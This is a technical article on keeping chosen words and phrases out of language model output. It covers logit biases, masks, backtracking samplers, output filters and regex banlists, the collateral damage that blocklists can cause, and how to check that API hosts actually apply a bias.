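# Banning phrases in language model output by constraining the sampler

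## How a model chooses its next token and where a ban can act

Banning a phrase means keeping it out of a language model's output or making it appear less often. Software can often do this without changing the model, because the model produces text one token at a time. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and a separate program called the sampler picks one. This cycle repeats until the text ends. Many bans work by interfering with the sampler's choice.

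People want to ban phrases for different reasons. Some are tired of stock phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the character name "Elara", the "voice barely above a whisper" and sentences built like "It's not X, it's Y". Companies want to keep profanity and competitors' names out of a chatbot's replies, and Amazon's cloud model service Bedrock offers a word filter for both (AWS, *Create your guardrail*). Developers also want to stop models from reproducing passages of training text, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. GitHub compares suggestions from its coding assistant Copilot, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on its site, and users can choose to block matches.

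The banlist is the list of words, phrases or patterns that the output should not contain. How strictly a system must enforce it depends on the use. One stray "Elara" in a story does little harm, but a bank might not accept even one obscenity.

### Tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or a part of one. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and joins tokens back into text. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, runs one on the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." The common name "Chuck" is a single token, the rarer "Mangione" splits into two, "Mang" and "ione", and "flugelhorn" splits into four. The tokenizer breaks a word down as far as it has to, even to single letters.

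This complicates a ban in two ways. First, the same word can correspond to several tokens. In Cook's example, " world" with a space in front is token 1917, and "World" at the start of a sentence is token 10343. The numbers also differ between tokenizers, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a list of token numbers made for one model may be useless for another. Second, many words can share a token. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", as in an example from Paech and colleagues, banning the token "cat" to block "catatonic" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Much of the difficulty of banning phrases comes from this mismatch between the strings people want to ban and the tokens the sampler works with.

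### From scores to a choice

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>* and *T* is the temperature, a number the operator sets, then

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so in principle every token has some probability, however low its logit. An unconstrained model can therefore write any string, and even a very unlikely phrase will appear if the model writes enough text.

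In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which widens the gaps and raises the probability of "all" to 0.59. A temperature of 10 makes the probabilities nearly equal, at 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. Typical default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0 (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*).

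The sampler could now take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), but the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. So most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. That has its own problem: a real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, most of them absurd at any given point, and their tiny probabilities add up to enough that some of them get drawn. Truncation rules cut off this tail. Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, writes them all in one form. The rule picks an allowed set *A*, and the new probabilities are

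$$P_{\text{new}}(i) = \begin{cases} P(i)/Z & \text{if } i \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *Z* is the total probability of the tokens in *A*. Dividing by *Z* makes the survivors sum to one again.

The rules differ in how they choose *A*. Top-p, introduced as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, so the threshold rises with the model's certainty. The recommended fraction is 0.05 to 0.1. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) with a fraction of 0.1, a top token at 0.8 sets the threshold at 0.08, and a top token at 0.05 sets it at 0.005, which lets many more candidates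 through.

Here are both rules on the four-token example, after a temperature of 0.5:

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | T = 0.5, then min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps only "All" and "the", because their probabilities already add up to 0.91. Min-p also keeps "your", whose probability is just above the cutoff of 0.059, a tenth of the top token's 0.59.

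Applying truncation before temperature can change which tokens remain as candidates. On the temperature-1 probabilities, top-p 0.9 would also have kept "your", and min-p 0.1 would have kept all four tokens. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates first by default.

### One generation step, and the places where a ban can act

Suppose the banned phrase is "thanks for all", and the text so far is again "So long and thanks for". The token "all" would complete the phrase. A ban can prevent this at six places, though not everyone has access to all of them.

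The earliest place a ban can act is the prompt. An operator can include an instruction not to use the phrase, and the model then computes its logits from input that contains the instruction. This needs no access to the sampler, and it can cover things that a list of strings can't capture, such as a tone. But it doesn't guarantee that the phrase won't appear, because nobody can predict how much an instruction will change a given logit, and naming the phrase may even make it more likely.

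A ban can act next on the logits. The sampler can add a fixed negative number, called a logit bias, to the score of a chosen token at every step. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "all" cuts its probability in the example from 0.44 to 0.10. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 on some of its models. A negative bias always makes a token less likely if it had a nonzero probability, but the word can still appear with a capital letter or as a sequence of other tokens. A fixed bias also applies regardless of context, so it makes "all" less likely in "after all" and "all day" too.

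A mask is the list of tokens allowed at one step, and it depends on the text so far. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. For each token in the vocabulary, a program tests whether the text would still obey the rule with that token added, and marks the token one if it would and zero if not. The sampler gives every token marked zero a probability of zero and draws from the rest. In the example, "all" is blocked after "thanks for" but allowed anywhere else. Testing the whole vocabulary from scratch at each step would be slow, so implementations often use a finite-state machine that tracks how much of a phrase has already appeared. A mask can guarantee that the phrase never appears if the test catches every way of splitting it into tokens, but the replacement may still read badly.

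The numbers for the bias and the mask, at temperature 1 and without truncation, are these:

| Token | No ban | 2 subtracted from the logit of "all" | "all" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The mask has the same mathematical form as Hewitt's truncation rule, with the ban determining which tokens belong to *A*. The remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, so "the" is a little more than twice as likely as "your" in every column. The mask therefore redistributes the probability of "all" to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, regardless of which of them leads to a sensible sentence.

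The order of steps also matters when a mask is used. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, remove forbidden tokens before truncation, and the example suggests why this is safer. If the mask removes "all" first, top-p 0.9 keeps "the", "your" and "that". If top-p comes first, it keeps "all", "the" and "your", and the mask then leaves only "the" and "your". If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.95, top-p would have kept only that token, and the mask would have left the sampler with nothing to draw.

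A ban can act on the text after the sampler has picked a token and added it. The *Antislop* sampler of Paech and colleagues checks for banned patterns after each new token. When it finds "thanks for all", it deletes everything back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This method, called backtracking, can replace "thanks", whereas the mask could only change what follows "thanks for". Backtracking can guarantee text free of banned phrases only if the program withholds words from the reader until they have passed the check and never stops retrying. By design, the *Antislop* sampler keeps the phrase if the second draw produces the same token.

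After the model generates its last token, a filter can examine the whole output. Bedrock's word filter takes up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each (AWS, *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*), and it replaces a blocked response with a message the operator wrote beforehand. Such a filter can guarantee that the exact string does not reach the reader, but the reader may not get an answer. The system could instead rerun the model until an output passes, which Ippolito and colleagues call retroactive censoring. They point out that this can leave no output at all when the model gives a forbidden passage a very high probability. Their alternative is a mask that checks whether each next token would complete a run of *n* tokens from the training data.

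The last place a ban can act is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training can make other continuations more likely at the points where the model used to begin a banned phrase. Paech and colleagues collect those points with their backtracking sampler. The change is stored in the weights, so it adds no work at generation time. However, this method requires access to the weights, and it cannot guarantee that the phrase never appears, because the softmax still gives it some probability.

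Models that reason before they answer generate tokens that the user never sees, as OpenAI explains. A mask applied at every step also constrains this hidden reasoning unless the operator exempts it, whereas a filter on the visible answer does not affect it. Someone who bans a competitor's name may well still want the model to reason about that competitor.

### Hard bans, soft bans and format constraints

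A hard ban prevents a phrase from appearing, while a soft ban makes it less likely but still allows it when the alternatives are much worse. Masks and whole-output filters are hard bans, at least for the strings they recognise. Prompts and further training are soft bans. A logit bias is soft if it is finite and equivalent to a mask if it is minus infinity. Backtracking can be hard or soft, depending on what the program does when the model keeps generating the phrase.

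A soft ban suits a word that is usually a cliché but occasionally the right one. Paech and colleagues use the example of "tapestry", which they want to suppress in general but still permit when someone asks for an essay about tapestries. If the logit of "tapestry" in such an essay is 6 above that of its nearest rival, subtracting 2 leaves it 4 above, and at temperature 1 the word is still about 55 times as likely as the rival. In a story where it led by only 0.3, the same subtraction makes it less than a fifth as likely as the rival. A hard ban would block the word in both passages, and the essay would have to describe tapestries without naming them. A soft ban cannot guarantee that a word never appears, which matters little for clichés but a great deal for a word that must not appear even once.

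A ban differs from a format constraint, although both often rely on a mask and the term constrained decoding (generating text while masking every token that would break a stated rule) covers both. A ban allows all texts except those that contain the listed strings, while a format constraint allows only texts that fit a given pattern. Maninger and colleagues use a format constraint to make a model write correct calls to web services. Their mask allows only the addresses, request methods and parameters in the service's published specification.

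A ban of moderate size removes a few tokens at some steps and none at most, while a format constraint may leave only a handful of tokens in the vocabulary to choose from. If a banlist omits a spelling, unwanted text can get through, whereas if a format constraint omits a valid option, the model cannot write a correct answer that needs it. A format constraint must also define when the output is complete, because half a web request is useless, but text without banned phrases satisfies a ban wherever it stops.

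## Choosing the phrases and writing them as patterns

A company that wants to keep competitors' names out of its chatbot's output already knows what to put on the banlist, but someone who wants to remove a model's stock phrases has to find them first. Readers notice some of them, but it takes counting to find out how often a phrase occurs and whether human writers use it just as much.

### Finding a model's stock phrases

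Paech and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, divide the rate of a pattern *p* in a model's output by its rate in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Both rates must use the same unit, such as occurrences per million words. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the pattern as often as people do. The researchers collected 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from each model and counted single words, pairs and triples. For the pairs and triples they first removed very common words, so "heart hammered against his ribs" became "heart hammered ribs". These are some of the highest ratios for gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google:

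| Pattern | Kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| elara | word | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | word | 3,833 |
| shimmered | word | 2,882 |
| stammered | word | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | triple | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | triple | 731 |
| said voice devoid | triple | 693 |
| felt profound sense | triple | 550 |

A word can have a high ratio and still be rare. If people use a word once in a hundred million words, a model that uses it 1,000 times as often still writes it only ten times per million. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum count as well. When Paech and colleagues compare models, they also require a pattern to appear in answers to at least three prompts, which keeps a character's name off the list if it is repeated often in only one story.

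They compared the lists of 67 models and found that models from the same family share many entries, while the lists of different families differ. They therefore recommend a separate list for each model. Still, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused triples for 68.7%.

Even two models from the same company can need different lists of banned phrases. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 language-technology papers from 2019 and had them write the rest. The human authors had used "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times and the older GPT-4o only 0.08 times, so banning the phrase would have been pointless for GPT-4o. An operator who switches models should count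 how often the new model uses each phrase.

### How the human text changes the ratio

In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on the human text used for comparison. GPT-6-sol's rate of "rather than" was 18 times that of the 2019 authors. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 papers from 2026, the model's rate was 2.24 and the human authors' was 1.06, a ratio of about 2. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that many of the 2026 authors had substantial help from language models. A comparison with recent text can therefore miss phrases that models have spread, while a comparison with much older text, such as Victorian novels, would flag ordinary modern words like "phone".

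The human text should also be the same kind of writing as the output. Paech and colleagues used general word frequencies for single words, and Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books for longer phrases, which suits fiction. Banning a word like "elara" would do little to improve business letters. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares model and human continuations of texts, and its English list includes words like "align", "crucial" and "potential".

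The ratio is undefined for phrases that never occur in the human text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares AI-written English with a matching human corpus. "Testament to" appears 222 times per million words in the AI text and 7 times in the human text, a ratio of about 32. "A testament to the" appears 163 times per million in the AI text and never in the human text. The usual fix is to add a small number to both counts, but the ratio then depends heavily on that number. If each corpus held a million words, adding 1 would give a ratio of 164 and adding 0.5 would give 327. Paech and colleagues avoid the problem by reserving 480 of the 2,000 places on a banlist for such phrases.

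Other statistics produce very different lists. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compares 1,400 AI-written chapters with 258 prize-nominated novels, using a score that divides the difference in a word's use by the uncertainty of that difference. Common words tend to score high because their larger counts make the difference less uncertain. The most distinctive AI word was "not", and banning it would make the English unusable. The plain ratio is more useful for a banlist because it favours words that a writer can do without.

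### Turning a phrase into a pattern

The entries on such a list are lowercase words, sometimes with gaps between them. Before banning an entry, someone has to decide which strings it should match. A plain string matches only itself, while a regular expression, or regex, is a formula that matches a set of strings.

Most entries should ignore capitalization, or a ban on "crucial" will miss "Crucial" at the start of a sentence. Names are harder. If a phone maker bans "apple" regardless of capitalization, its model can't mention the fruit. If it bans only "Apple", the model can still write "APPLE" but can't begin a sentence with "Apple juice".

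A leading space is a crude way to mark the start of a word. The entry " cat" correctly ignores "bobcat", but it misses "cat" after a quotation mark or at the start of a line. The regex symbol `\b` works better because it matches the boundary between a letter, digit or underscore and anything else. The software of Paech and colleagues has a similar rule, so banning "cat" does not affect "cation". A program that checks text during generation has to wait for the character after "cat" to determine whether the word has ended.

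A pattern also has to cover a word's inflections. Paech and colleagues count "flicker", "flickered" and "flickering" separately, and each is on the lists of more than 90% of the models. The regex `\bflicker(?:s|ed|ing)?\b` matches all three and "flickers". A pattern that allows any ending can match unintended words. For example, `\brust\w*`, meant for "rusty" and "rusted", also matches "rustic" and "rustle".

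The pattern for an entry like "heart hammered ribs" has to allow for the missing words, since almost nobody writes the phrase without them. In `\bheart\s+hammered\s+(?:\w+\s+){0,3}ribs\b`, `\s+` matches one or more spaces or line breaks, and `(?:\w+\s+){0,3}` allows up to three words between "hammered" and "ribs". Paech and colleagues instead remove the common words from the output before comparing it with the entries.

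When an entry doesn't need the features of a regex, a plain string is better because anyone can read and check it. A badly written regex can also slow generation, since the program runs it often and over long texts.

### A pattern for "it's not X, it's Y"

Some constructions have no fixed words beyond a frame, and only a regex can describe them. Paech and colleagues found "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in some models as in human writing. This is a simple pattern for it, to be used with capitals ignored:

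```
\bit(?:['’]s not| is not| isn['’]t)\s[^.!?]{1,80}[.,;—]\s*it(?:['’]s| is)\b
```

The first bracket matches three ways to write the negation, with a straight or curly apostrophe. `[^.!?]{1,80}` matches X, which can be up to 80 characters long and can't contain a period, exclamation mark or question mark. The pattern then matches a punctuation mark and the "it's" or "it is" that introduces Y.

The pattern matches "It's not a house, it's a promise", but also ordinary conditionals such as "If it's not too late, it's worth calling the clinic." Putting `(?<!if )` at the front excludes matches that follow "if", though the pattern still matches "When it's not raining, it's a pleasant walk." Paech and colleagues use five patterns for this family of constructions and have added exceptions to most of them. One pattern excludes a match if the word after "it", "they" or "you" ends in "-ly" or is on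 a list of more than thirty words, including "still", "already" and "remember".

The simple pattern also misses some sentences it should catch. "This isn't a house. It's a promise" gets through because it begins with "This". So does 'It's not a "house." It's a promise', because a quotation mark stands between the full stop and the second "It's". Adding `["”]?`, an optional closing quotation mark, after the punctuation fixes the second example. *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) describes the same fault in a tool that checks prose for signs of AI writing. The tool split sentences where a space followed the closing punctuation, so when a quotation mark came there instead, it read two sentences as one. It therefore missed "Useful, but incremental", the phrase a collaborator had complained about.

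### When a ban hits the wrong text

The simplest error is matching a banned word inside a longer word. Without word boundaries, a ban on "ass" also blocks "class" and "passage". Adding boundaries prevents this, but longer obscenities that start with the same letters then need their own entries.

Word boundaries don't help when the banned word is also a name, as with the novelist Philip K. Dick. Elara is a moon of Jupiter, so a ban that improves a storytelling app would interfere with an astronomy lesson. A ban also causes problems when a model has to quote a phrase or explain why people dislike it. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, searched human-written Mandarin for the equivalent of "not X, but Y" and found 38 cases, of which 5 were quotations or remarks about the wording itself.

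A pattern can also correctly match the construction it describes in a sentence that needs it. For example, if a user reports that a faster processor didn't help, a model can usefully reply that the problem is the disk and not the processor. Peng and colleagues had a Claude model label 307 uses of the Mandarin construction by five commercial models, and then audited the labels. A hard ban would remove all 307 uses, although the correction was necessary in 45.9% of them, accurate but unnecessary in 52.8%, and faulty in 1.3%.

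The case against a hard ban on "rather than" is even stronger. Two of Zamaraeva's team read uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, so by either reader's judgment a ban would delete about ten acceptable uses for every annoying one. They also disagreed about which uses were annoying. Of 652 uses, 116 annoyed at least one of them and only 13 annoyed both.

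Profanity lists can do more serious harm. The makers of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined 100,000 of the discarded pages and found that only 31% belonged to groups of mainly sexual content. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a sample of discarded pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless, and several of these were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

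The researchers also used a statistical model trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. This may be partly because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. Some Black speakers, for instance, have reclaimed a slur that the list bans.

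These percentages don't predict what the same list would do to a chatbot, because discarding a whole page for one word is much harsher than blocking the word. The matching problem is the same, though, and a chatbot with this list would struggle to answer some medical questions or to quote some speakers accurately. A low overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for some pages, as the C4 list's average of about 8% of all pages hid the 42%. The amount removed also depends greatly on the list. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a filter based on Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, removed less than 1% of sentences.

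### Exceptions, review and testing

Exceptions handle errors that someone has foreseen. They can be written into the regex, like the one for "if", or kept in a separate list of strings that the program must leave alone. The software of Paech and colleagues has such a list and automatically protects the markers that separate conversation turns. An operator could also lift a ban whenever the user's message contains the banned word, so that the model can use the name when answering a question about Elara. That works for clichés but would let any user switch off a ban on slurs.

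Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects, and they recommend that a person review any banlist before it goes into production. The reviewers should include people who speak the dialects and know the subjects in which the words are common. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all to build training data. A soft ban limits the damage from doubtful entries that survive review. An operator may decide that a hard ban on slurs is worth some false matches, and should then find out how many there are.

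This takes an afternoon. Let the model answer a few thousand realistic prompts without the ban, including prompts on the subjects and in the dialects most at risk. Search the answers with each pattern, draw 50 matches at random and read each in context. The reader should judge whether it really is the phrase or construction in question, and whether the text would be worse without it. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol make the first of these judgements on 50 matches per pattern from each set of papers, and a human check of a smaller sample gave similar results for the two least accurate patterns. These are the shares of correct matches:

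| Pattern | 2019 papers | 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| rather than | 100% | 100% |
| not only X but Y | 100% | 98% |
| not X but Y | 58% | 84% |
| X, not Y | 38% | 94% |

Matches for the pattern "X, not Y" were correct 94% of the time in one set and 38% in the other, so patterns have to be tested on the kind of text the ban will apply to.

A sample of 50 matches gives only a rough estimate. If 42 are correct, the true share of correct matches probably lies between 71% and 92%, and even if all 50 are correct, up to about 6% of all matches could be wrong. The number of harmless passages altered also depends on how often the pattern matches. A pattern that matches 200 times in 1,000 answers and is wrong 16% of the time would alter 32 of them. Counting the wrong matches separately by subject and dialect will show whether they fall mostly on one group, as they did in C4. Someone also has to read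 a random sample of the answers with no matches to find out what the patterns miss.

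## Lowering the scores of chosen tokens

The simplest way to enforce a banlist is to give a negative logit bias to the tokens that spell its entries. The operator sends a map from token IDs to biases with each request. This takes a few lines of code and works acceptably for single words but badly for phrases.

### The arithmetic of a bias

The softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so adding *b* to a logit multiplies that token's exponential by *e<sup>b</sup>* and leaves the others alone. The token's odds against all other tokens together, *P*/(1 − *P*), change by the same factor. At temperature 1, the new probability is

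$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P e^{b}}{1 - P + P e^{b}}$$

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a bias of −2 on the first. Since *e*<sup>−2</sup> is about 0.135, the first token's 0.5 shrinks to 0.068. The three numbers now add up to 0.568, and dividing each by that total gives 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35. Stronger biases give these results:

| Token | No bias | −2 | −8 | −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
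| first | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> |
| second | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| third | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A bias of −8 divides a token's odds by almost 3,000. At −100 the probability is still above zero, but the token will never appear in practice, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes values like −100 as a ban.

How far the probability falls depends on where it started:

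| Starting probability | After −2 | After −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.77 |

A bias of −8 is almost a hard ban on a token that was one option among several, but a token the model was almost certain to write will usually still be chosen. Lowering a token's probability from *p* to *q* takes a bias of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is −4.6 to go from 0.5 to 0.01 and −11.5 to go from 0.999 to 0.01.

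If the program adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, the factor becomes *e*<sup>*b*/*T*</sup>, so at a temperature of 0.5 a bias of −2 acts like −4. With greedy decoding, a bias changes the output only if it changes which token ranks first. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written by the company behind the game AI Dungeon about six months after GPT-3's release, gives an example. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 gave the token " Paris" a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to 20%, about what the formula predicts. This was still above the runner-up, " par", at 18%, so the greedy answer stayed the same. Under random sampling, the same bias would have halved the number of answers that began with " Paris".

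### Why a bias fails for phrases

Latitude then raised the penalty to −10, and GPT-3 answered " paris" in lowercase, which its tokenizer builds from " par" and "is". When Latitude also penalized " par", the model wrote "France is a country", which avoided the banned word but no longer gave the right answer.

A bias applies to a single token, so each form of a word needs its own. AI Dungeon let players ban words from their stories, and some banned "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character's death. Latitude, the game's developer, searched GPT-3's vocabulary for the word regardless of capitalization, found the tokens " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly", and set the bias for all three to −100. The vocabulary had no single token for the lowercase form without a leading space, so GPT-3 could still assemble that form from smaller tokens.

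For words made of several tokens, Latitude penalised the first token and acknowledged that this could block acceptable words that start the same way. Penalising the last token can likewise block words that end the same way. In *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone tried to ban "assume" by setting the bias of two tokens to −100. This had no effect because the token IDs came from an older model's tokenizer. In the right tokenizer, "assume", " assume" and " Assume" are single tokens, but "Assume" without a space is two, and banning the second would also interfere with "presume", which ends in the same token.

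Phrases often contain no good token to penalise. Suppose that each word of "voice barely above a whisper" is one token. Penalising all five would make "a" rarer throughout the text. Penalising only " whisper" avoids this, but a mild bias reduces harmless uses of the word by a larger proportion than the cliché. After "voice barely above a", a model might give " whisper" a probability of 0.98, while in a sentence about two people talking in a library it might give it 0.05. A bias of −2 lowers the first probability to 0.87, a cut of 11%, and the second to 0.007, a cut of 86%. A bias of −8 removes most of the clichés, but also nearly all other uses of " whisper".

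A longer banlist does more damage because each new entry penalises more tokens at every step. In a large comparison by Paech and colleagues, covered later with backtracking, token banning stopped working on long lists.

### Bad-words lists

The obvious fix is to make the penalty depend on the preceding tokens. Two widely used programs for running open models, Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM, do this. Transformers takes a list of token sequences as `bad_words_ids`, while vLLM takes plain strings as `bad_words` and splits them into tokens itself. Both block only the last token of a sequence, and only when the earlier tokens have just appeared.

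For "voice barely above a whisper", the program compares the last four tokens of the text with the first four of the entry at every step. It blocks " whisper" only when all four match, as in "her voice barely above a". The block lasts one step, so if the sampler picks " murmur" instead, " whisper" is available again at the next token. An older version of the code, in vLLM's *logits process*, adds the smallest possible logit to the entry's last token if the preceding tokens match, and zero if they don't.

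Transformers also has a soft version, `sequence_bias`, which adds a finite bias instead of blocking the sequence completely. In the whisper example, a bias of −8 would cut the cliché's probability from 0.98 to under 0.02 without affecting the library scene, so there is much less reason to keep the bias small.

This solves the problem of shared fragments for entries longer than one token. If the entry is "cat" followed by "atonic", the program blocks "atonic" after "cat" and leaves "cat" itself alone. It doesn't help with single-token entries, because the program applies their bias at every step, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*.

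The larger weakness is that the block acts only once the text already reads "voice barely above a". The best remaining word may then be "murmur", which produces the same cliché. Hugging Face suggests two remedies. The first is beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps those with the best total scores. A candidate that runs into the ban can then lose to one that began the sentence differently. The second is to bias the beginning of the phrase as well. An entry for "voice barely above" acts two words earlier, but it also affects "her voice barely above the noise of the engine".

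Spaces and capitals need as much care as before. In an example from Hugging Face, a small Qwen model completes "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump Sr." A bias of −10 on "Trump" changes nothing, because the model writes the token with a leading space. The same bias on " Trump" produces "Donald John Harper", which is fluent but false. For hard bans, Hugging Face advises setting the tokenizer to add the leading space. That covers a word in the middle of a sentence, but a word without a leading space, such as one at the start of a line, needs a second entry.

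vLLM tries to add both forms automatically, and its code has a gap. It always lists the form without a space, but it adds the form with a space only if both have the same number of tokens. Under a tokenizer like GPT-3's, "suddenly" takes at least two tokens and " suddenly" takes one. Banning "suddenly" would therefore block the rare form and leave the common one free. Typing the space into the entry doesn't help, because the code strips it. The way around this is to look up the number of " suddenly" and give it a logit bias of −100, which vLLM also accepts. It limits the length of the list too, and rejects a request whose entries produce more token sequences than the server's maximum.

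Neither program catches a phrase that the model spells with different tokens from those on the list. The section on tokenizers covers how to fix this.

### Who can use a bias in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use all of this. Customers of the big commercial services mostly cannot.

As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page restricts logit bias to "supported Chat Completions models", meaning some of the models available through the older of its two text interfaces. The newer interface, Responses, has no logit bias field. In *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports trying logit bias in July 2026 on nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the three versions of GPT-5.6, and getting an unsupported-parameter error from every one. These tests predate the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's reference for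 Chat Completions now lists several GPT-6 models and still includes the bias field, with a general warning that support differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed logit bias as unsupported on the reasoning models there in July 2025.

Anthropic's own interface has no bias parameter. The company's second interface, which accepts requests written for OpenAI's, ignores the parameter, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. This is worse than returning an error, because someone who uses this interface to move a working program from GPT-4o to Claude gets normal answers and no sign that the ban has stopped working.

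Open models on rented servers are the best option for people without their own hardware. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, listed 115 models with logit bias when Schmalbach filtered its catalogue on July 29, 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o. The catalogue was sometimes wrong. One host of a Qwen model advertised support but rejected every request that contained a bias. A host of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, accepted a bias of −100 and ignored it.

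The same model can also behave differently from one request to the next. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, the service picks a host at random, with better hosts more likely, and may pass a request to one that doesn't support all its parameters. These settings prevent both:

```json
"provider": {
  "only": ["HOST"],
  "allow_fallbacks": false,
  "require_parameters": true
}
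```

The first two lines restrict the request to one named host, and the third excludes hosts that don't claim to support everything in the request. A host's claim may still be wrong, as the Qwen case shows, so it is worth testing.

### How to test whether a host applies the bias

A bias of +100 gives the clearest answer, because it should force the model to write one token over and over. A second test with −100 then checks the ban itself. This code prepares both for GPT-4o, using the tokenizer library and two of the example words from OpenAI's help page:

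```python
import tiktoken
enc = tiktoken.encoding_for_model("gpt-4o")

def token_id(text):
    return str(enc.encode_single_token(text))

push = {token_id(" microwave"): 100}
ban = {token_id(w): -100 for w in ("time", " time", "Time", " Time")}
```

For an open model, the token IDs come from that model's own tokenizer. The function raises an error if a word is more than one token, which is useful to know before banning the word.

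The first step is to send any harmless question with `push` as the bias and a limit of five tokens. If the host applies the bias, the answer is "microwave" five times. An ordinary answer means the host ignored the bias. If some other word repeats, the token number belongs to a different tokenizer. The developer who couldn't ban "assume" would have found that mistake in a minute with this test.

You can then test the ban by asking the model to finish "Once upon a" 20 times without a bias and 20 times with `ban`. "Time" should appear in nearly all of the first set and none of the second. If it still appears in the second, it helps to check how the model spelled it. With an open model that reasons before answering, it's best to turn reasoning off for the test, since it may use up all five tokens.

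The test should use the same host, temperature and top-p as the real requests. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer noted that a bias worked on one chat version of GPT-5 only with a temperature of 0 or 1 and a top-p of 1. A ban on that model would have passed a test at temperature 1 but failed in an application running at 0.7. OpenAI has since scheduled the model for retirement, but other hosts could have similar restrictions.

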